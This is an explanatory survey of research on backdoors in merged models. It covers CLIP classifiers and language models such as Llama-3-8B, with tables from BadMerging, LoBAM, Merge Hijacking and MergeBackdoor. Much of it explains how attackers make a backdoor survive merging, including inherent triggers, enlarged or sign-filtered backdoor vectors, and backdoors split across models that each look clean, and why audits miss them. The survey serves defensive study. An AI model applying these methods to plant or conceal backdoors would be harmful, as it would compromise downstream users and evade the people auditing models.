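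The path isn't exactly straight, so the backdoor fails on some images partway along it. BadMerging therefore also trains the attacker's model on blends of its own features and the base model's. On the largest CLIP model tested, ViT-L/14, this kept ASR at around 90%, while ordinary backdoor training with the same kind of trigger did clearly worse. It isn't obvious why blending helps. By the formula above, a straight blend of two features that both favour the attacker's class favours it too, so the blends add a new demand only for images where the base model's features don't clearly favour that class. Perhaps the blends mostly make the attacker's model favour the class more strongly, which leaves room for the path to bend.

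### Why neither condition is enough alone

Zhang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. They merged models for the same six tasks as in their tests of ordinary backdoors, and the attacker again supplied the CIFAR100 model.

| What the attacker used | ASR before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | AdaMerging with Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent trigger only | 0.45% | 18.2% | 52.27% | 42.17% | 23.22% | 11.47% |
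| Backdoor training only | 100% | 21.76% | 5.24% | 2.9% | 7.85% | 2.39% |
| Both | 100% | 98.14% | 99.26% | 96.71% | 99.48% | 99.15% |

Under task arithmetic, the two parts reached 18.2% and 21.76% on their own and 98.14% together. Backdoor training without an inherent trigger fails because the coefficient is too small, as with ordinary backdoors.

The inherent trigger alone failed when the merge included a CIFAR100 model without a backdoor. Its ASR was 18.2%, whereas the same kind of trigger worked on 96.44% of images when nobody contributed a CIFAR100 model. The clean CIFAR100 model was almost immune to the trigger before merging, with an ASR of 0.45%. Training on the attacked task without a backdoor seems to repair much of the base model's weakness, and much of that repair carries over into the merge even at a coefficient of 0.3.

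In the toy example, an honest contributor might change the lead from +1 to 1 − 5λ, which is negative when the coefficient λ is above 0.2. A backdoored contributor might change it to 1 + 5λ. The attacker's weights therefore mainly have to leave the existing response to the trigger in place and strengthen it a little, whereas an ordinary backdoor's weights have to create that response at a third of their strength.

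This also explains why the merging algorithms rank differently in the first two rows of the table. TIES and RegMean keep the merged model closer to the base model, which weakens a backdoor that depends on the attacker's weights but strengthens a trigger that depends on the base model's weaknesses. An attack that uses both can still rely on one when merging weakens the other, and its ASR varies by less than three percentage points across the five algorithms. When the attacker's task was 100 ImageNet classes, its ASR ranged only from 99.84% to 99.98%.

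### More tasks and larger models

The number of merged models had some effect:

| Tasks in the merge | ASR | Average accuracy with the backdoor | Average accuracy, all models clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75.72% | 75.76% |
| 4 | 99.89% | 77.63% | 77.71% |
| 6 | 98.14% | 76.39% | 76.51% |
| 8 | 92.52% | 76.29% | 76.34% |

These merges used task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, however many models were merged, so the dilution described in the previous section doesn't explain the fall to 92.52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to interference from the other contributors' task vectors. That seems right, although eight tasks are too few to tell whether the decline would continue. The person merging the models would see nothing suspicious in the accuracy columns.

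Other changes mattered less. ASR was between 96.28% and 99.48% across three sets of six tasks, and between 98.14% and 99.95% across three target classes. On ViT-L/14, ASR was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower than on the smaller models, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models are harder to fool with a small patch. When one contributed model carried several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target, average ASR fell only from 98.8% to 96.5% as the number of backdoors rose from five to fifteen.

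All the tests in the table combine models for different tasks. When every contributor trains on the attacked task, each clean model helps repair the weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that ASR declined as they averaged more of these models but stayed above 90%. Pawlak and colleagues later measured a much lower ASR in this setting. With six models merged at a coefficient of 0.2, BadMerging reached 34.94% on CIFAR100 when all six were for CIFAR100, compared with 99.92% when the other five were for different tasks.

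The two papers use different target classes. Pawlak and colleagues averaged their results over five CIFAR100 classes (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale). A trigger may have more trouble moving an image into one of these, because such similar classes compete for the highest score. With ImageNet classes as targets, BadMerging still reached 96.95% in a merge of six same-task models. So an inherent trigger doesn't guarantee survival, and it is most likely to fail when the merge includes several clean models for the attacked task.

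### Backdoor vectors

Adding more of a backdoor vector to a clean model strengthens the attack, as described earlier. Pawlak and colleagues also used these vectors to compare backdoors.

They first measured the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors:

| Pair of vectors | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two task vectors for the same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two backdoor vectors, injected triggers | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
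| Two backdoor vectors, inherent triggers | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Models backdoored with inherent triggers resemble each other more than clean models trained for the same task do. This is probably because they all start from the same base model and exploit the same few weaknesses in it, which training strengthens by changing similar weights. The base model has no such weakness to an arbitrary patch, so each training run learns to detect the patch in a different way.

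If two backdoor vectors come from subtracting the same clean model, they share that model's peculiarities, which alone could give a cosine of about 0.5. So the gap between inherent and injected triggers is more informative than either value by itself. The last row is also hard to explain simply, because an injected trigger doesn't exploit the base model's weaknesses, yet its backdoor vector is closer to an inherent trigger's than to another injected trigger's.

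Pawlak and colleagues then found that adding a second backdoor vector to a model that already contained one made the first trigger more effective, often by a lot. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in the random seed used to make them or in the position of the patch, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. The effect also didn't always work in both directions. A small amount of a BadNets vector made the BadMerging trigger more effective, but not the reverse, and a backdoor with a smaller patch strengthened one with a larger patch more than the other way around.

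The position result suggests that the weights respond to something more general than one patch in one corner. If so, two attackers who contribute to the same merge could strengthen each other's backdoors without coordinating, provided they want the same wrong answer.

#### One backdoored model and nine clean ones

The hardest test in the paper merges one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task, at a coefficient of 0.1. It includes ordinary and strengthened versions of the BadNets and BadMerging backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues strengthen a backdoor by combining several backdoor vectors into one and keeping only the entries whose sign is the same in all of them. The table also shows results for six models at a coefficient of 0.2.

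| Backdoor | CIFAR100, ten same-task models | ImageNet100, ten same-task models | CIFAR100, six same-task models | CIFAR100, six models for different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected trigger | 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.25% | 2.04% |
| Inherent trigger | 27.29% | 84.01% | 34.94% | 99.92% |
| Injected trigger, strengthened | 12.23% | 29.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Inherent trigger, strengthened | 97.21% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

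Without strengthening, the injected trigger was no better than chance in same-task merges, but the inherent trigger kept a good part of its effect even when the attacker's task vector was scaled to one tenth. The CIFAR100 figure of 27.29% is an average with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the result depended heavily on the target class and the training run.

Strengthening made both kinds of trigger survive. According to the paper, the entries with consistent signs hold the essential part of the backdoor, and removing the rest leaves less to interfere with other models. The size of the remaining entries may matter at least as much. The published algorithm computes each vector by subtracting a different clean model from the same backdoored model, then sums the vectors without averaging them. The main inherent-trigger results combine five vectors, so the remaining entries are about five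 times as large as in a single backdoor vector.

Scaling the vector by five puts those entries into the merge at about full strength when the coefficient is 0.2, and at about half strength when it is 0.1. For the injected trigger on CIFAR100, ASR was 100% at 0.2 and 12.23% at 0.1. If that merge also combined five vectors, these results are what one would expect from a backdoor with a threshold somewhere above half strength.

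Pawlak and colleagues tested a control that kept the same number of entries but chose them at random, and with six same-task models the injected trigger reached only 0.48%. But entries that agree in sign across all five vectors are probably also among the largest, so a random selection would lose much of the vector's length. A better test of the two explanations would compare the sign-consistent vector with an ordinary backdoor vector multiplied by five.

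### Is access to the base model the root cause?

Pawlak and colleagues identify every contributor's full access to the base model as the core vulnerability in merging, because it lets an attacker find inherent triggers. Two points support this view. Contributors need the model to fine-tune it, so their access can't simply be withdrawn. And before the strengthened version, the only backdoor that survived at all in their tests was the one with an inherent trigger.

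But their own results don't support the claim as stated. The strengthened BadNets backdoor uses a fixed patch that has no special effect on the base model, and it reached 100% in every merge of six models. The attacker needed the base model only as a starting point for fine-tuning, as every honest contributor does. Access to the base model's weaknesses is therefore not necessary for survival, and BadMerging's results against five clean CIFAR100 models show that it isn't sufficient either.

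A more likely root cause is that the attacker can submit any weights, and the usual merging algorithms add them in proportion to their size. An inherent trigger helps the attacker because a backdoor vector of ordinary size is then often enough. Without one, the attacker has to make the vector larger, which makes the attack easier for a careful user to notice. In the merge of six different tasks, the strengthened injected backdoor lowered average accuracy from 66.93% to 65.66%, whereas BadMerging didn't lower it.

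The evidence for the root-cause claim also comes only from CLIP models merged by task arithmetic, as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge. Language models are a useful test of the claim, because a backdoor in a language model can survive merging when its trigger is an ordinary rare word.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many people can't afford to fine-tune every weight of a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

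W_new = W + BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is a small number called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether BadMerging still works when the attacker has to use LoRA. They merged six ViT-L/14 models by task arithmetic, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task.

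| How the attacker fine-tuned | Distance from the base model | ASR after merging |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 129.37 | 98.56% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4.22 | 46.78% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.30 | 57.33% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 7.99 | 58.62% |

They conclude that LoRA changes the weights too little for the attack to succeed. But at rank 8, the attack kept more than half of its success rate, even though the attacker's model had moved less than one twentieth as far as with full fine-tuning. BadNets, fine-tuned with LoRA in the same way, reached a success rate of 1.86%. An inherent trigger would account for this difference, since much of its effect comes from the base model and doesn't depend on how far the attacker's weights move.

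In LoBAM, the attacker enlarges the backdoor vector before publishing the model. This combines both routes to survival, because the trigger is inherent and the backdoor is larger than training alone would make it. Yin and colleagues tested LoBAM on three sets of six tasks, with the attacker supplying a model for CIFAR100, house numbers or handwritten digits.

| Merging algorithm | BadMerging with LoRA, range over three sets | LoBAM, range over three sets |
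|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 51.82–57.63% | 96.38–99.31% |
| Task arithmetic | 40.36–57.33% | 98.77–99.40% |
| TIES | 39.84–65.70% | 98.12–99.94% |
| AdaMerging | 10.20–36.02% | 73.66–85.86% |

AdaMerging resisted LoBAM better than the other merging methods did, but not reliably. Under AdaMerging, LoBAM's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.55% when the other five contributors also used LoRA, and at least 97.59% with smaller CLIP models. The number of merged models affected LoBAM about as much as it affected BadMerging. For the set with CIFAR100, ASR was 100% with two models and 95.38% with eight.

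Yin and colleagues argue that it matters what the attacker enlarges. As evidence, they report that ASR fell below 1% when they multiplied all the backdoored model's weights by more than two. However, this also enlarges the base model's weights, and a network with every weight tripled is unlikely to do anything useful, with or without a trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't show that enlarging the backdoor vector is better than enlarging the attacker's whole task vector, which would have been the closer comparison.

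A more serious gap is that LoBAM measures only ASR, not how well the model performs its ordinary tasks. Enlarging part of a model's weights could damage that performance, and an attacker will have trouble getting anyone to merge a model that performs badly. LoBAM does report that its model can be about as far from the base model as a clean one is (57.03 against 61.82), but a change of normal size can still be harmful.

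### Language models

Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried LoBAM on language models. Their own attack, Merge Hijacking, also enlarges a backdoor vector but does more to preserve ordinary performance. The attacker derives the vector from several text tasks, so that it depends less on any one of them, and removes part of the vector to reduce interference. The attacker then enlarges what remains before training the model on its advertised task.

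The main experiments use Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, all fine-tuned with LoRA. As in the baseline test described earlier, the attacker supplied the paraphrase model, and a rare word had to make the merged model reply with one fixed word. The two clean models judged whether a sentence answers a question and whether a tweet contains hate speech. These are the results for Llama-3-8B under task arithmetic:

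| Attack | ASR | Paraphrase score | Question score | Hate-speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| BadNets | 0% | 68.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| LoBAM, moderate enlargement | 0.4% | 54.6% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| LoBAM, greater enlargement | 100% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 74.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

LoBAM could make the backdoor survive merging, but only by obviously damaging the backdoored model. Before merging, that model scored 6% on the paraphrase task with moderate enlargement and 0% with more, so nobody who checked it would have used it. Merge Hijacking lowered the merged model's score by 3.4 points on the paraphrase task and by at most one point on the other tasks. Its attack success rate was 100% under task arithmetic for all three language models. Under three other algorithms, including DARE, the rate ranged from 89.2% to 96.8%, so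 the lowest result was slightly below the "more than 90%" in the paper's summary.

This is further evidence against treating inherent triggers as the root cause, because Yuan and colleagues picked a rare word without looking for one that already affected the base model. The type of trigger still made a difference. ASR on paraphrases was 87.6% when the trigger was a whole sentence, 78.2% for an unusual grammatical structure and 54.2% for a pair of symbols.

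The 0% attack success rate for BadMerging in Yuan and colleagues' comparison is not informative. They skipped the step that prepares the trigger and used their rare word instead, which removed one of the two conditions BadMerging depends on. The attack success rate was also 0% before merging, so the model had never learned the backdoor. Whether a language model's inherent triggers would survive a merge as well as CLIP's remains an open question.

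In their tests, enlarging the backdoor vector raised ASR on paraphrases from 0% to 100%, but at the largest size they tried, accuracy on the question task had fallen to 69.8%. Oddly, ASR on the two other tasks was 100% even with no enlargement, although in their other experiments ASR on all three tasks rises and falls together. One of those figures may be a mistake, so it would be unwise to infer a precise threshold from them.

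Survival also depended on the attacker's share of the merge. With equal shares, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% as the number of tasks rose from two to six. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the attacker's share in a merge of three models, ASR was still high at a share of 0.2. Below that, both the attack and the paraphrase skill weakened.

Most of these tests use small classification tasks, with 500 examples for training and 500 for evaluation, and a one-word reply is easy for a backdoor to produce. The attack success rate fell when the attacker wanted a longer output. The attack still worked on harder tasks in a merge with a public code-writing model, succeeding on 97.4% of school mathematics problems and 93.0% of programming problems. It was weaker in a merge with two public mathematics models whose training the researchers had not controlled, one of them from Nvidia, where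 it succeeded on 81.2% of paraphrase questions and 76.8% of mathematics problems.

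## What new problems arise when the models come from different makers?

Fine-tuning a downloaded model requires trusting whoever trained it, but merging six models requires trusting six makers as well as the maker of the base model. These makers may know nothing about one another.

The chance of including a backdoored model grows with the number of contributors. If 1% of public models had backdoors and models were picked at random, a merge of six would include at least one backdoored model about 6% of the time, and a merge of 27 about 24% of the time. Most ordinary backdoors would fade in a merge that large, so the risk to the merged model grows more slowly than the chance of including a backdoored one, and could fall. But merging separately made models also creates problems mostly unrelated to the number of models.

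### What each side doesn't know

The attacker usually doesn't know the other models, the merging algorithm or the merging coefficients. This seriously hinders an ordinary backdoor but matters much less for an attack designed for merging. Zhang and colleagues repeated BadMerging with an attacker who had the other contributors' task vectors. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 98.14% to 100% when the attacker targeted their own task, and from 96.28% to 97.93% when they targeted someone else's. The rates were already close to 100%, so the test doesn't measure how much this knowledge would help a weaker attack.

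The attacker at least knows which base model the other contributors use, because they all have to share the same one. *Model Merging* (2026) experimented with 27 models from the Hugging Face Hub, all descended from Mistral-7B. An attacker's model built on a popular base like this one could be merged with many others.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) assumes that the person merging the models has only the contributed weights and doesn't know whether any of them contain a backdoor. The models' documentation often doesn't help. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 98,000 models and found that 39.35% listed their training datasets and 25.40% listed hyperparameters, the settings used in training. These figures count entries in a structured record, so some makers may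 have described their training elsewhere. But even a record with every field filled in would prove little, because an attacker can name a respectable dataset and leave out the poisoned examples.

People usually merge models that are derivatives of other models, and derivatives tend to have less documentation. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face. On average, a model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it.

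An attacker can work around what they don't know more easily than a defender can. The attacker can download the base model and test as many merges as they like before publishing anything, whereas the defender has to look for a trigger that could be almost anything.

### How federated learning differs

Federated learning also combines the work of contributors who keep their data private. In each of many rounds, a server sends the current shared model to the contributors, each of them trains it on their own data, and the server averages their changes into the shared model. In merging, each contributor trains alone and hands over a finished model once.

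Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers in traditional federated learning know the tasks and can access the honest contributors' gradients, which makes it easier to plant a backdoor. In one variant, the attacker also shares part of the model with the honest contributors and can adjust the backdoor training accordingly. An attacker in a merge can't see what the other contributors are doing or correct a failed attempt.

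Repeated rounds also let an attacker rebuild a backdoor that averaging has weakened. Suppose that each contributor's changes have a weight of 0.1, and that honest training removes a tenth of the backdoor in every round. If s is the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, and 1 is full strength, then

s_new = 0.9s + 0.1

The strength starts at zero and rises to 0.1 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 0.96 after thirty. In a one-off merge with the same weight, it stays at 0.1. This invented example assumes that the attacker takes part in every round and that the effects simply add up, but it shows why an attack that works in federated learning may fail in a merge. Tampered training code has a similar advantage in continual learning.

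Removing a contributor is easier in merging than in federated learning. Someone who suspects one model can redo the merge without it, if they still have the separate models and know what went into each. In federated learning, honest contributors train their later changes on a shared model that already includes the attacker's changes, so subtracting the attacker's changes doesn't give the model that would have existed without them.

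### Attacks on someone else's task

Zhang and colleagues tested off-task attacks, which target another contributor's task, with the same six CLIP models as before. The attacker supplied the CIFAR100 model and chose a target class from one of the other five tasks. These are the attack success rates:

| Target class (task) | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | AdaMerging with Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
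| Acura RL (cars) | 96.28% | 90.26% | 89.21% | 95.03% | 90.75% |
| Cabin (scenes) | 99.98% | 99.5% | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Forest (satellite images) | 99.96% | 99.58% | 98.92% | 99.83% | 99.54% |
| Stop sign (traffic signs) | 99.06% | 96.85% | 92.88% | 97.91% | 96.3% |
| Bengal cat (pets) | 99.19% | 99.36% | 97.93% | 99.55% | 99.33% |

The rates in the table run from 89% to nearly 100%, but the attack's rate under task arithmetic was lower, at 86.82%, when the target class was another car model. With the Acura as the target, average accuracy on the six tasks stayed within 0.1 percentage points of a clean merge's, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The rate for an ordinary BadNets patch aimed at the Acura never exceeded 1.41%.

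#### The shared text encoder

CLIP's score for a class is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one that an image encoder V makes from the picture x and one that a text encoder T makes from the class name c:

score(c) = V(x) · T(c)

Contributors normally fine-tune only the image encoder. Earlier research found that also training the text encoder brings no benefit, takes more computation and makes the model worse at handling arbitrary classes. Keeping the text encoder fixed also helps merging, because each class name then has the same representation in every contributed model.

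It helps the attacker for the same reason. T("stop sign") is the same list of numbers in the attacker's model as in the traffic-sign model, so the attacker can train the image encoder to move any triggered picture towards those numbers without having the traffic-sign model or its training data. If enough of this effect survives the merge, the merged model gives "stop sign" the highest score whenever it classifies a triggered picture and the possible labels are traffic signs.

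The attack is harder when the task contains other classes with similar names. Suppose each class is represented by only two numbers: (1, 0) for "80 km/h limit", (0.9, 0.44) for "120 km/h limit" and (0, 1) for "dog". If the trigger moves a picture's features to (3, 1), the scores are 3 for the 80 km/h limit, 3.14 for the 120 km/h limit and 1 for the dog. The attacker's target, the 80 km/h limit, scores well above the dog but slightly below the other speed limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly lower rates on cars and traffic signs to this kind of similarity.

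#### What the attacker has to know

Apart from the base model, the attacker needs little more than the name of the target class. They can train the trigger against many unrelated class names instead of the other classes in the task. A trigger that makes "Acura RL" score higher than hundreds of arbitrary names will probably beat the names in the real task too. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four more tasks, each made up of the Acura and randomly chosen other classes. The same contributed model had an attack success rate of 95.77% to 97.55% on them.

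Pictures of the target class help the attacker but aren't required. A cruder version of the attack without them had an average success rate of 63.1% for the Acura and 81.7% for the cabin across three merging algorithms. The attacker does have to guess that the merged model will handle a task containing the target class, which is easy for stop signs but harder for one particular car.

Including a benign model trained for the attacked task gives some protection. When Zhang and colleagues merged only the five benign models by task arithmetic, the off-task trigger worked on 61.08% of car pictures, while the on-task trigger worked on 96.44% of CIFAR100 pictures. The gap probably arose because the five models included one for cars but none for CIFAR100. Adding the attacker's model raised the off-task rate to 96.28%.

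These results depend on CLIP's shared text encoder. With conventional image classifiers, each contributor trains a separate final layer for their own classes, so a model for everyday objects has no "stop sign" output for an attacker to target. Language models are more like CLIP, because models with the same base share a vocabulary. In the Merge Hijacking experiments described earlier, the trigger also produced the attacker's fixed word on the other contributors' tasks.

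Fine-tuning has a partial equivalent, since the backdoors planted in BERT also affected tasks the attacker had never seen. But there, all the weights came from one source before the user changed them, so it was clear where to look. If a merged model starts to misread traffic signs, an investigator would suspect the traffic-sign model first, but that model may be clean.

### Checking the parts does not certify the whole

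Testing every contributed model before merging isn't enough, because the merged model can show behaviour that none of them shows alone. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 in the base model, and produces some unwanted behaviour with a strength equal to their product. Model A has the weights (2, 0) and model B has (0, 2). The product is 0 in both, so neither shows the behaviour. Averaging them gives (1, 1), whose product is 1, so the merged model does show it.

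A tester could try every possible input on model A and find nothing, because the behaviour doesn't exist in that model. This differs from an ordinary backdoor, which is present in the contributed model but which testers miss because they don't know the trigger.

Averaging the weights of two models can create behaviour that neither model had. This can happen because each layer of a neural network works on the output of the layer before it, so the network multiplies weights from different layers together. If the behaviour were a linear function of the weights, averaging two models that lacked it would give a model that also lacked it.

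The toy example shows only that this is possible in principle. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it in image models, BERT and large language models with an attack called MergeBackdoor. The contributed models have an ASR no better than random guessing, and even the best-informed detectors find nothing wrong with them, but the merged model can have an ASR of nearly 100%.

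#### What this means for audits

Even if a platform scans every uploaded model, the results can be misleading about a merge of those models, because the merged model has different weights. Clean models can produce a backdoored merge, and a model with an ordinary backdoor can produce a merge in which the backdoor no longer works.

Testing pairs of models can also miss unwanted behaviour that appears only when three or more are merged. Suppose the behaviour depends on the product of three weights, and three models have the weights (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The average of any two contains a zero, so the product is zero and every pair passes the test. The average of all three is (1, 1, 1), and the behaviour appears. Testing every combination would require many more tests, since six models can form 57 merges of two or more.

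A user only has to test the one of these that they intend to use, but they have to test it with its final coefficients and repeat the audit if those change. In the two-weight example, a coefficient of λ for both models gives a product of 4λ², which is 0.36 when λ is 0.3 and 1 when λ is 0.5. If the behaviour becomes noticeable at a coefficient of 0.5, the merge passes the audit at 0.3 and fails it at 0.5.

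Wang and colleagues call for security audits throughout the merging pipeline. This puts much of the burden on whoever merges the models, who may have fewer resources than the platform or the original developers. Audits can also miss a backdoor, even in the merged model. When Zhang and colleagues ran one well-known detector on BadMerging's contributed and merged models, the average anomaly score was about 1.2, below the detector's alarm threshold of 2.

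MergeBackdoor seems to require more from the attacker than BadMerging, which needs only one malicious model. An attack that divides a backdoor between several models presumably needs all of them to end up in the same merge. If someone had an independent 10% chance of choosing each of two such models, they would choose both only 1% of the time. But the choices may not be independent, because an attacker could advertise the models as a good combination.

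Both merging and ordinary fine-tuning can activate some dormant backdoors. Merging poses a particular difficulty because the missing part of the backdoor can come from another model that has also passed inspection.

### Tracing a merged model's origins

Someone who finds a backdoor in a merged model will want to know which contributor it came from. Hugging Face lets makers name a model's parents, but this is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent. They also note that methods for working out a model's history from its weights often assume a single parent, which excludes merged models.

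#### Recovering the recipe

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate which models went into a merge, and how much each contributed, if the investigator supplies a list of candidates. Most merging algorithms add up scaled task vectors, at least roughly, so the tool looks for the coefficients α that best reproduce the change from the base model to the merged model. It compares parameters sampled from the same positions in each model, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes.

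The merge by hand from the first section shows how this works. Model A's task vector was (0.6, −0.4, 0.1), model B's was (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), and simple averaging changed the base model's weights by (0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The first two weights give two equations:

0.6α_A + 0.2α_B = 0.4

−0.4α_A + 0.8α_B = 0.2

Both coefficients must be 0.5, and these values also fit the third weight. If the investigator didn't know about model B, the best fit with A alone would give A a coefficient of 0.32 instead of 0.5 and would leave out B entirely.

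The tool uses task vectors because the candidate models' full weights are almost identical. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.99, so a regression on the full weights would be very sensitive to noise. Task vectors from separate training runs are usually close to perpendicular, which makes their contributions much easier to separate.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on public merges whose makers had published the recipes. One of them, Monarch-7B, combines three language models with coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous", partly because two of the three task vectors were almost the same (correlation 0.987) and partly because the merge used DARE, whose random deletions add noise.

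A later model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B. The tool correctly gave Monarch-7B a coefficient of 1.000 when it was among the candidates, but gave one of the grandparents 0.44 when the list contained only older ancestors. That grandparent was not a direct ingredient, but an investigator who didn't already have a good idea of the answer could easily mistake it for one.

The evidence for the tool is promising but limited. In a separate test of parentage with 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 false ones, the tool made no false matches, but Bin Adil and Aamir say this shows only that it made no errors at that scale. The tool can't handle merges that change the number of layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing what the model does, which defeats most of the tool's comparisons.

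Even a perfect recipe wouldn't identify the malicious model, because the coefficients show only how much each model contributed. An investigator who knew the trigger could redo the merge several times, leaving out a different model each time. For an ordinary backdoor, the attack success rate should fall when the attacker's model is left out. A backdoor like the one in the two-weight example would disappear when either of the two models was left out, and each model would look harmless on its own.

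#### Merges of merges

People also merge models that are themselves merges. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) used model cards to reconstruct the family trees of such models and followed the two longest branches in each. Laufer and colleagues found lineages of almost 40 generations on Hugging Face, counting fine-tuning and other changes as well as merging. They followed only the first parent listed for each merge, so a merged model can have many more ancestors than its lineage shows.

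If every generation averages two unrelated models, an ancestor's share of the weights halves each time. After three generations, the model has eight great-grandparents with a share of one eighth each, and an ordinary backdoor from one of them would probably have faded. But public models are often related. If the same backdoored ancestor has a half share in both parents, it also has a half share in their child, so the merge doesn't dilute the backdoor.

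Monarch-7B's two parents are nearly identical, so averaging them would preserve almost everything they share, including any backdoor from a common ancestor. This suggests that an inherited backdoor can survive merging in practice. Repeated merging makes a backdoor harder to trace but doesn't reliably weaken it.

### How common are merged models, and has an attack happened outside the laboratory?

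The best available counts come from *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), which covers links from text-generation models to their descendants in a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. There were 11,594 merge links and 22,928 fine-tuning links. A merge of three models creates three links, so there must be considerably fewer merged models than merge links.

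Laufer and colleagues found that, across all types of model, merges are "considerably more rare" than other ways of deriving one model from another. This is compatible with Cebrian's figures, because merging is mainly done by people who work on language models. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common with language models than in computer vision. They also found that the descendants of merged language models had 30% more downloads on average than those of their unmerged siblings. A small number of merges may therefore reach many users. All three studies rely on makers to declare how their models are related, and none gives the total number of merged models.

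None of the studies of merging attacks or of public repositories discussed in this section documents a backdoor that spread through a merge outside the laboratory. *RogueMerge* (2026), which presents another attack on merged language models, reports running its experiments in isolated environments and putting no malicious weights into public repositories.

The closest real-world evidence concerns other threats. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them in code on GitHub, and 136 of those had a total of 419 fine-tuned descendants. None of the recurring patterns in the developers' code included a check on where the model came from. The study shows that people reuse unsafe models, but it covered fine-tuning, not merging. The database flags files that can run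 malicious code when loaded, altered architectures, and unsafe operations at runtime. A backdoor hidden in ordinary weights fits none of these categories, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

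## Does surviving one kind of change predict surviving another?

Surviving one kind of change predicts surviving another only to a limited extent. Fine-tuning and continual learning are similar, so a backdoor that survives one has a fair chance of surviving the other. Merging works differently, so a backdoor can survive fine-tuning but not merging, or the reverse.

The fixed patch from *BadNets* mostly survived gentle fine-tuning in the traffic-sign network that Pham and colleagues tested, but its attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 5% when Zhang and colleagues merged six CLIP models. The two tests used different networks and data, so the kind of change may not be the only cause of the gap.

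### Three changes as movements of the weights

Call the attacker's published weights θ_adv, and let δ be the difference between them and the weights that someone finally uses. For fine-tuning, δ is the sum of all the clean training steps:

δ = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here g_t is the clean gradient at step t and η is the learning rate. Continual learning adds a term r_t for whatever limits forgetting, such as the gradient of EWC's penalty or of the loss on replayed examples:

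δ = −η [(g₁ + r₁) + (g₂ + r₂) + … + (g_T + r_T)]

Methods that freeze weights instead set the corresponding entries of δ to zero. Pham and colleagues treat even ordinary fine-tuning as continual learning with two tasks, first the attacker's training and then the user's clean training. In their framing, losing the backdoor is a case of catastrophic forgetting.

For merging, the attacker's model is θ_base + τ_adv. Subtracting that from the merged weights gives

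δ = (λ − 1)τ_adv + λ × (the sum of the other contributors' task vectors)

Since λ is normally below 1, the first part moves the model back towards the base model. Clean fine-tuning does not do this automatically, and undoes the attacker's changes only where the new gradients happen to push the weights in that direction.

### How far does a merge move the model?

Suppose six contributors have task vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the merging coefficient λ is 0.3. The backdoored model moves back by 0.7 along its own task vector and forward by 0.3 along each of the other five. By Pythagoras, the total distance is

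√(0.7² + 5 × 0.3²) = √(0.49 + 0.45) ≈ 0.97

So the merge moves the model almost as far as the attacker's fine-tuning did. Assuming right angles is reasonable for models trained on different tasks, because Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between their task vectors. Using 0.042 instead of zero changes the answer to 0.96.

Suppose a user fine-tunes the backdoored model on a new task, and this moves the weights by 1 at right angles to the attacker's task vector. The weights move nearly the same distance as in the merge but in a different direction, so the fine-tuned model still contains all of the attacker's task vector, while the merged model contains 30% of it.

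Merging models for the same task is a stronger example, because it moves the weights less than merging models for different tasks but does more damage to the backdoor. With the cosine of about 0.56 that Pawlak and colleagues measured for CIFAR100, merging six models with a coefficient of 0.2 gives a distance of 0.63, compared with 0.92 at right angles. BadMerging's ASR was much lower when the models were for the same task.

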